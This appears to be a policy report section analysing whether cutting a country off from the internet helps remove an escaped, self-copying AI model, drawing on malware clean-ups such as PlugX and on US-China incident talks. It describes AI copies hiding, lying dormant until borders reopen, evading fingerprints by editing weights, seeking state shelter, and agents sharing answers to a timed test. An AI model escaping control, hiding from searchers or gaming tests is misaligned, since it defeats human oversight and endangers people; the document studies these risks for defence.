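### A border closed early and a border closed late

Suppose that a private model of about a terabyte escapes in another country. Its developer announces the escape within a day, and a country with 1 per cent of the world's machines suitable for running it closes its internet border that night, when the AI has made ten copies. If the copies landed at random, there is a 90 per cent chance that none is in the country. If the AI doubles weekly and the cut blocks 99.7 per cent of contact, the cut delays the first arrival by about eight weeks on average. Officials can use those weeks to patch machines, require identity checks from anyone who rents powerful computers, and look for the developer's fingerprint wherever the weights could be stored.

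Meanwhile, teams abroad could still use the internet to help them remove copies, unlike after a global shutdown. This is the best case for quarantine, and the argument's premises are fairly plausible here. But if the teams abroad made no progress, the ten copies would become about 2,560 in eight weeks, and the government would face a far greater danger when it reopened the border than when it closed it.

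Now suppose the same government closes the border after forty copies have arrived. This stops more copies from entering, but those inside can still reach one another over the domestic network. If the government shuts down that network too, it slows their spread but also cripples the teams looking for them.

The teams have to delete copies faster than the copies multiply. If the number of copies doubles each week, that means deleting more than half of them each week. At 75 per cent a week, the forty copies would fall to one in a little over five weeks. At 60 per cent, it would take about 116 days, longer than the 87 days of Iran's wartime cut. At 50 per cent or less, the number would never fall, however long the border stayed closed.

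Isolating a country after copies of the AI have entered therefore helps that country mainly if new copies would otherwise keep arriving faster than its teams could delete them, or if the copies already inside depend on help from abroad. It may help neighbouring countries more, because fewer copies would try to enter them, but they would be asking the isolated country to bear most of the burden.

### Reopening

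Before reopening, a government that closed early has to find out whether people abroad have removed the AI, and it has little control over that. A government that closed late also has to find out whether any copy remains at home.

Gruetzemacher identifies two nearly certain ways to keep the threat from returning. A country could keep some connections cut indefinitely or replace its network and computing equipment. Either would be so expensive that leaders would probably refuse unless the AI had already done almost unimaginable damage. A hidden AI would also probably stay quiet, tempting leaders to restore the connections.

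Repeated searches would help but could not prove that every copy was gone. Suppose there are 1,000 copies and each search finds 90 per cent of those that remain. On average, one copy would be left after three searches and 0.01 after five. But if 1 per cent of the copies are on machines that no search covers, ten will remain after any number of searches.

Waiting for signs of activity has a similar flaw, because a copy that was waiting for the border to reopen would show none. If officials saw an even chance that an active copy remained, and such a copy had a 90 per cent chance of revealing itself in any month, the chance that it remained would fall to about 9 per cent after one quiet month and about 1 per cent after two. But if they began with a 40 per cent chance of an active copy, a 10 per cent chance of a waiting one and a 50 per cent chance of none, the chance that a copy remained would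 never fall below about 17 per cent, however many quiet months passed.

For some diseases, health authorities can judge when an outbreak is over. They declare an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, because that is twice the longest usual incubation period. No similar waiting period can show that an escaped AI is gone, because a stored copy can stay inactive indefinitely and still be run later.

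Officials could narrow the search by tracking computers instead of files. A terabyte model needs a group of data-centre chips, and a country could inspect the few places that have them. These inspections would show that no large copy was running in the country, even if some were still in storage. A 27-billion-parameter model runs on one large chip, so officials would have many more places to inspect.

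A more realistic condition for reopening is that new copies cannot multiply. If each copy makes *R* new ones on average before someone deletes it, and *R* is below one, every arrival leads to 1/(1 − R) copies in total, or two if *R* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. With ten arrivals a week, the country would eventually have to delete 20 or 100 copies a week, respectively. If *R* were one or more, deletion would never catch up. Officials could estimate *R* by releasing harmless test programs and timing how quickly people found them, although an AI would hide better.

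This condition also gives the weeks of isolation a clear purpose, which is to lower *R* through patches, identity checks and trained search teams. A government that only guarded its border during that time would have the same *R* as before and more copies outside.

Reconnection should then happen in stages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* advises responders to stop restored machines from synchronising with others that may still be infected, and to change passwords and test a few machines before gradually restoring network access. Gruetzemacher suggests that data centres restart in a "safe mode" for checks before they resume normal work. If the authorities have also cut the power, they could disconnect the networks before turning it back on, to keep the AI contained.

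A government could apply the same method to its territory by reopening one region while keeping that region separated from the rest of the country. A copy of the AI that had been waiting might then become active where it could do less harm, unless it could tell that the rest of the country was still closed. If the number of copies in the region rose, the government could close the region again without repeating the national shutdown.

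## The argument that isolation creates havens

According to the argument that isolation creates havens, copies of an escaped AI inside a closed country may outlast a successful clean-up everywhere else, because the people abroad who know most about them can't inspect or delete them. During Iran's wartime internet cut, for example, a security engineer in Paris could have known the exact address of an infected server in Isfahan and had no way to reach it.

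A government can keep foreigners away from a machine without isolating its internet, by ignoring their requests. The argument therefore has to show that isolation makes removing an escaped AI harder than such a refusal would.

### How outsiders remove hostile code

Most hostile programs need instructions, servers or money, and investigators target whichever they can reach. They can seize a server that sends commands to infected machines, or take over the domain name or address that the machines contact and direct it to their own computer, called a sinkhole. Through the sinkhole, they can sometimes order the program to delete itself, which is called remote disinfection. Investigators can also notify companies whose customers are infected, freeze the accounts that pay for the servers, and stop sales of equipment.

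| Tool | Government refuses to help but leaves the links open | Government closes the border |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing a server inside the country | Fails, because only local police can enter the building | Fails for the same reason |
| Taking over a name or address managed abroad | Works | Fails, because infected machines inside cannot reach it |
| Remote disinfection | Works technically, but usually needs consent to be legal | Fails |
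| Notices to hosting companies and internet providers | Some companies may act anyway, unless the government forbids it | Email fails, but an embassy can still deliver a notice |
| Freezing payments | Works on foreign accounts only | Works on foreign accounts, which copies inside can no longer use anyway |
| Stopping sales of chips and parts | Works slowly, apart from smuggling | No different, because goods do not travel over the internet |

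National isolation stops outsiders from using sinkholes, disinfecting computers remotely and scanning for infections. These are the tools that outsiders can use without the help of the isolated country's government. They rarely do so, because a judge in Pennsylvania, for example, can authorise the FBI to alter a computer in Ohio but not one in Nigeria. Isolation would matter most in an emergency so serious that governments were willing to ignore that legal limit.

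Remote methods can work even when someone resists them. In September 2024 the FBI disrupted a network of more than 200,000 infected routers, cameras and other consumer devices in the United States and elsewhere. The hackers worked for a company in Beijing, and the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* reports that they tried and failed to prevent the operation. The FBI could not enter the company's office, but it took over the network without Chinese help.

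### PlugX: a clean-up that needed each country's consent

PlugX is a program that gives hackers remote control of Windows computers. One version also spreads on USB drives, so it can reach computers that aren't connected to a network. SecurityWeek reports that court documents attribute this version to Mustang Panda, a hacking group that the Chinese government paid to develop it.

Computers infected with PlugX contacted a single IP address for orders, and in September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over that address for $7. Aime and Meslay (2024) report in *Unplugging PlugX* that between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses then contacted it each day, and about 2.5 million over six months, from more than 170 countries. The number of infected computers was probably much smaller, because many connections change address regularly. The Record reported that in a one-day sample about 15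 countries, led by Nigeria, India and Iran, accounted for over 80 per cent of the infections.

Whoever held the address could tell PlugX to delete itself. Sekoia also designed a longer program that would clean any USB drive plugged in at the time and restore its owner's files. Neither method could reach offline computers or infected drives that were not plugged in, SecurityWeek noted.

Either method would have meant changing strangers' computers under more than 170 sets of laws. Sekoia instead offered what it called "sovereign disinfection", in which each country's cybersecurity or police authorities would receive data on infections in their territory and decide whether to remove them. Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts* describes this approach.

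Thirty-four countries asked for the data and 22 expressed interest in disinfection, but only ten carried it out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. The Paris prosecutor's office and a cybercrime unit of the French gendarmerie supervised the work. Sekoia spent a week building a website where national officials could select networks to clean. When a computer at a selected address next contacted the sinkhole, the sinkhole sent it the cleaning program. The campaign sent 59,475 of these programs to 5,539 addresses, a small part of the number that contacted the sinkhole in one day.

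The FBI learned the technique from the French and used it only on computers in the United States. It first tested that the commands would not damage the computers or collect their contents. Help Net Security's *FBI removed PlugX malware from U.S. computers* (2025) reports that a federal court issued the first of nine warrants in August 2024 and that the last expired on 3 January 2025. The FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. Schneier on Security's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* reports that at least 45,000 American IP addresses had exchanged messages with the control server since September 2023. One laptop may use dozens of addresses in a year, so these figures don't show what share of infected machines the FBI cleaned.

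Neither operation covered about 160 of the countries where Sekoia had seen PlugX. Most of these countries had open internet links throughout, so the infections remained because of a lack of consent, interest or staff, and isolation played almost no part.

If Iran had closed its internet border during the campaign, however, its infected computers could not have contacted the sinkhole. Sekoia's data would have shown almost no Iranian infections, though nearly all of them would have remained. Iran could still have cleaned its computers by pointing the control address to a domestic server and sending the same command from there. It would have needed the French instructions first, much as closed networks needed to learn how to stop WannaCry.

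People could also have carried PlugX back on USB drives. Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* describes a variant that appeared in Papua New Guinea in August 2022 and in Ghana, 10,000 miles away, the following January. Infections also appeared in Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

An escaped AI would be harder to remove than PlugX. PlugX kept contacting an address that its operators had abandoned, and it had a command for deleting itself. An AI that could choose where to look for instructions wouldn't have to depend on one address, and its developer may not have built in a way to delete copies on other people's machines.

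### Why an AI might end up in a closed country

An isolated country becomes a haven only if copies are inside, the country has machines that can run them, and its government doesn't remove them. Copies may arrive by chance before the country cuts itself off, as the earlier estimates for countries of different sizes showed. An AI might also choose to copy itself there because of the country's politics.

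*Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that by the time a company noticed an escape, the AI could already have "begged refuge in the datacenter of some rogue state". The page presents this as one of several possibilities, including small copies of the AI running on stolen computers. It assumes the AI is smarter than people and hides its plans until it can get away, and it doesn't explain why a state would agree to shelter the AI.

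Some governments might have a reason to shelter an escaped AI. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and the leading American companies don't publish their best models' weights. A government without access to either might welcome a model that could write software and break into foreign banks. But it would have to use some of its scarcest computers to run a program it hadn't built. It could reduce the risk by copying the weights to machines with no network connection and making the model work under supervision. The state could then use the model without giving the AI most of what it had asked for.

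METR argued in November 2024 that an AI might not need a friendly state to avoid being shut down. In its scenario, self-copying agents earn money, buy or rent computers and spread them among many hidden clusters. After consulting specialists, METR concluded that agents that competently used known methods of staying anonymous could probably frustrate most attempts to shut them down. If that is right, an AI could hide in Germany or Canada, and isolating a country would add one more hiding place to many.

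Hiding would probably not be so easy. Large clusters use a lot of electricity and have to be bought, which leaves records. The agents would also need a steady income, which Claude Opus 4.7 failed to earn when researchers tested it. These obstacles are much greater for a terabyte-sized model than for a small one.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, claims that shutting down servers stops working once AI systems can copy themselves reliably. It adds that copies which hide better or earn more would gradually replace the others. After a partial clean-up, the copies that searchers missed will tend to be the ones that hide best. If those copies change as they spread and pass on what helped them hide, each new search will be harder.

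Even with open links between countries, no one would have the authority to shut down every copy of an escaped AI. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when agents spread across many organisations, no one has the power to order them all shut down. Copies may also keep running unnoticed after their owner believes it has shut them down.

The number of countries makes complete removal harder still. If each of 170 countries had an independent 99 per cent chance of removing every copy on its territory, the chance that all of them succeeded would be 0.99¹⁷⁰, or about 18 per cent. If only 20 countries had suitable machines, it would be about 82 per cent. The chances would not be independent, since countries can share methods, but one country's failure is enough for the AI to survive.

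### Whether enough chips are inside

The four countries most often discussed as possible havens differ enormously in computing power. Public estimates are incomplete and mostly date from 2025 or earlier. The last column uses the earlier figure that holding a terabyte of weights takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

| Country | Public evidence | Copies of a terabyte model it could hold |
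|---|---|---|
| China | Epoch AI, a research institute, put its share of the world's AI supercomputing at about 15 per cent in 2025 | Thousands |
| Russia | The largest supercomputer of the technology company Yandex had about 1,600 A100 chips in 2021 | About 120 on that machine, if it did nothing else |
| Iran | No reliable count; officials gave its Simorgh supercomputer, opened in 2021, a speed of 0.56 petaflops | Probably few, but unknown |
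| North Korea | South Korean researchers reported in 2025 that its scientists were using consumer graphics cards | Probably none, unless it has chips that outsiders don't know about |

The Chinese share could be far from the true figure, because it comes from a sample that covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing power. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. If 140,000 chips had 80 gigabytes of memory each, together they could hold more than 10,000 copies of a one-terabyte model.

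China can also buy some advanced chips legally. Nvidia's H200 is the best that American export licences allow, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Eight of them could hold a terabyte of weights. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few because it was trying to build its own chips, which he thought were many years behind. He has an interest in saying so, and even if he is right, an escaped AI would still run on the Chinese chips, only more slowly.

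The figure for Iran's Simorgh supercomputer measures its performance in conventional scientific computing, which fewer than 20 of Nvidia's H100 chips could match. The figure is a poor guide to what Iranian companies and security services own, since they would not advertise smuggled chips.

Smaller models can run without data-centre chips. A good gaming card has enough memory to run a compressed version of the 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself in Palisade's tests. All four countries have such cards, including North Korea if the South Korean report is right. So a closed country with few data-centre chips is a plausible haven only for smaller models, which are usually less capable.

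Export controls work too slowly to shut down a haven that already has chips. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, more than half would still be running after six years. Restrictions on new sales do limit how many copies a haven can run at once, which makes them more useful before an escape than after it.

### A government that doesn't know

PlugX shows that an infection can last for years without anyone protecting it. The owners of infected American computers were typically unaware of the infection, even after several public reports. An AI that used little computing power on a rented server might also go unnoticed. A government that knew of no infection would have no reason to search for one.

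Outsiders often find what the responsible company or government has missed. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of AI agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to exchange answers to a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers soon found other sites where agents had gathered. These agents may have been running on OpenAI's own computers the whole time, but anyone with an ordinary internet connection could look for the traces they had left. If a country isolated its internet, outside volunteers could not search its websites this way.

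A closed country would have to replace foreign help with its own staff. China has a large security industry and could do so more easily than most. Iran, which has been cut off from foreign colleagues and software for months at a time, would find it harder. Isolation therefore hinders the removal of an escaped AI most where the government is willing to act but lacks knowledge that a foreign engineer could have supplied.

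### Why strict control might help removal

Authoritarian governments could plausibly be better at removing an escaped AI. Russia keeps a register of hosting companies, and its FSB can order operators to disconnect a single customer. Chinese cloud companies check their customers' identities. Neither government has to persuade an independent judge before searching a data centre. In the United States, the FBI got its first warrant to delete the PlugX malware from infected computers about eleven months after the security company Sekoia had taken over an address used to control it.

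The eleven-month delay mattered little with PlugX, which nobody was using. It would be far too long if copies of an AI doubled each week, and a government that could search every large data centre within a day would have a great advantage. It could also keep the domestic network running during the search if it was confident its teams could work faster than the copies spread.

Strict control also has gaps. The Chinese and Russian governments designed their internet controls mainly to monitor what people read and write, and WannaCry still spread through Chinese police offices and universities. Registers and identity checks apply to companies and their customers, but an army or intelligence service may keep civilian inspectors out of its own data centres. An escaped AI could find its best hiding places there. Subordinates may also conceal an infection for fear of punishment, so leaders may have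 wrong information despite their extensive powers.

Another objection to the haven argument is that a completely closed border also acts as a quarantine, because the copies inside can't attack anyone abroad. Other countries can clean up their own machines and prepare for the border to reopen, while people in the closed country bear the risk. So people outside are most at risk when the border blocks their engineers but still lets some of the AI's traffic out.

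### The one-way border

Many ordinary firewalls let a computer inside start a connection to the outside and receive the reply, but drop any connection that starts outside. A country can do the same at its border, as Russia did with its "reverse blocking" during the September 2026 election. The private addresses on Iran's domestic network have a similar effect.

A one-way border of this kind would help an escaped AI. Foreign engineers couldn't scan or log in to its machines, but its copies inside the country could still rent foreign servers, send commands to machines they had broken into and receive new software in reply.

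A one-way border wouldn't block every method of removal. Computers infected with PlugX contacted the sinkhole themselves, and the sinkhole sent the cleaning program back as a reply, which such a border would have let through. The same approach would work on an escaped AI only if outsiders could take over something that its copies contact. A complete cut would block this method too, but it would also cut the copies off from their targets abroad.

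North Korea is the closest thing to a national example. Most of its computer users can reach only Kwangmyong, a domestic network separate from the internet. The country has 1,024 public internet addresses of its own, and its foreign connection runs mainly through China Unicom and, since 2017, the Russian company TransTelekom. Outsiders can see very little of what runs inside.

Yet North Korean hackers have done great damage abroad. The FBI blamed them for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Many of these hackers work from China and other countries, and they route their attacks through computers elsewhere. North Korea is therefore a mixed example, because some attacks that appear to cross its closed border start outside it.

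In early 2022 an American hacker using the name P4x, working alone from his home, took most of North Korea's public websites offline several times by overloading the few machines that connected the country to the internet. This did not give him access to Kwangmyong, the country's internal network, so a copy of an AI there would have kept running, though it might have lost contact with the outside for a while.

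The same narrow connection could help contain an AI in Pyongyang. Foreign companies can easily block 1,024 known addresses, and two providers could cut the lines. But an AI could control a machine abroad over a very poor link, and it could hide its North Korean address by sending commands through a hacked computer in another country. North Korea is short of chips, so it seems more likely to protect the people and money behind an AI running on rented servers abroad than to host a large one itself.

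### A government that denies an outbreak

Suppose copies of an escaped AI are running in several of a country's cities and its government denies it. If the country is still connected to the global internet, outsiders can check. Sekoia could count infected addresses in Iran without asking the Iranian government, and researchers could similarly scan the machines they can reach for signs of the AI. They might then publish the evidence or warn the hosting companies.

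If the government cut the country off from the global internet, much of that evidence would disappear, because infected machines would vanish from foreign data along with clean ones. But a government that denies an outbreak usually wants business to continue as normal, and isolation would cost money and attract attention. Denial and isolation would be easiest to combine if the government already had another reason to cut the connection, such as the war and protests that led to Iran's shutdown.

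China's response to SARS in 2003 shows how denying a problem can affect efforts to remove it. Officials had reported 37 cases in Beijing, but Jiang Yanyong, a retired military doctor, told foreign journalists that hospitals were treating many more. On 20 April, the government admitted to 339. The health minister and the city's mayor lost their posts. Beijing then closed schools, quarantined about 30,000 people and built a hospital in about a week. The World Health Organization lifted its warning against travel to the city in June.

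The government that had hidden the outbreak was also very good at stopping it. Four weeks of denial would do more harm with an AI that doubled weekly, because search teams would start with sixteen times as many copies to find. Isolation would also have made Jiang's warning harder to send, so a closed border can prolong the delay that denial causes.

### A government that shelters the AI

A government that knows about the copies can protect them even with every internet link open. Foreign police can't enter the building, local hosting companies can ignore notices, and officials may give the AI electricity and a false customer name.

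Russia has protected cybercriminals in this way for years. In 2014 American and European authorities disabled GameOver Zeus, a network of between 500,000 and a million infected computers that criminals used to steal banking passwords. The United States charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running it and later offered $3 million for information leading to his arrest, but Russia did not hand him over. The authorities could disable the network because the infected computers were spread around the world, and they did so by taking over the system those computers used to communicate.

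An AI sheltered on machines inside Russia would keep its main copies after such an operation. Outsiders could shut down its servers abroad, freeze its foreign accounts and stop its suppliers, but the copies in Russia could start again with other servers. While Russia's internet links to other countries were open, a foreign intelligence agency could also try to break into the machines and delete the weights. Cutting the links would prevent this, or at least make it take years to prepare, as Stuxnet did.

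Other countries could still use force, because a closed internet border doesn't protect a data centre from a missile, and satellite images can show large buildings and their power supplies. But China, Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, which would deter an attack far more than a firewall would. A bombing raid might also miss stored copies of the AI, and it would hurt people who had no part in the decision.

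Isolation adds least to a haven of this kind, since the AI's safety depends mainly on the government's protection. It could even make sheltering the AI less useful to the government. An AI that couldn't reach foreign banks or companies couldn't earn foreign money for the government, which would probably want to leave at least one outward connection open.

A country may shelter criminals only temporarily. In January 2022 the FSB arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil and said it had acted at the request of the United States. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and such cooperation largely collapsed. A government's willingness to remove an AI could change just as quickly, in either direction.

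### What the US–China incident channel could change

China and the United States have agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House announced the agreement on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, and China's State Council confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

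The statements don't specify which incidents count, who would answer a call or what information the two sides would share. Before the summit, Bessent said the talks had covered agents acting out of control and cyberattacks by groups other than governments, according to the news site Arab48. These topics are close to the problem of an escaped AI.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one trigger for using the channel might be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He says both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents at home, then agree on when to notify each other. They would probably also need dedicated technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects the channel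 to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

The choice between these triggers could decide whether the channel would help against an escape. An AI that quietly rents computers harms nobody at first, so under Chan's version the first call might come long after the AI first copied itself. Triolo's trigger would bring an earlier warning, and if the copies doubled weekly, each week gained would halve the number that Chinese or American teams had to find. But it might also produce so many calls that officials stopped treating them as urgent.

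A warning could also include information that outsiders could no longer use once the country was cut off. The developer could share a fingerprint of the weights and other identifying details without handing over the model. But an exact digital fingerprint changes if a single number in the file is altered, so an AI could evade detection with a tiny edit. Investigators would also need a way to recognise a slightly altered model, such as a set of test questions with distinctive answers.

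All this would help a government that didn't know about the copies or how to find them, but it would do little about one that wanted to keep them. China could report that it had deleted every copy, and the United States would have no way to confirm this unless China allowed inspections, which neither side has mentioned. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information. The channel would also have to use lines separate from the public internet, or a national cut might disable it when the two governments needed it.

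Progress since September has been modest. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents and expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. When the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control.

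Trump announced the next day that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. Officials could hardly rely on such vague promises if an AI escaped.

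The channel covers two countries, though they have most of the world's advanced chips. India, Nigeria and Iran, where PlugX was most common, are not part of it, and neither is Russia. Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin on the same trip, but the three agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks.

China could still use the channel to help with a possible haven in North Korea. If American investigators traced an AI's commands there, they could ask Beijing to have China Unicom filter or cut its line to Pyongyang. TransTelekom's line would stay open unless Moscow agreed to do the same.
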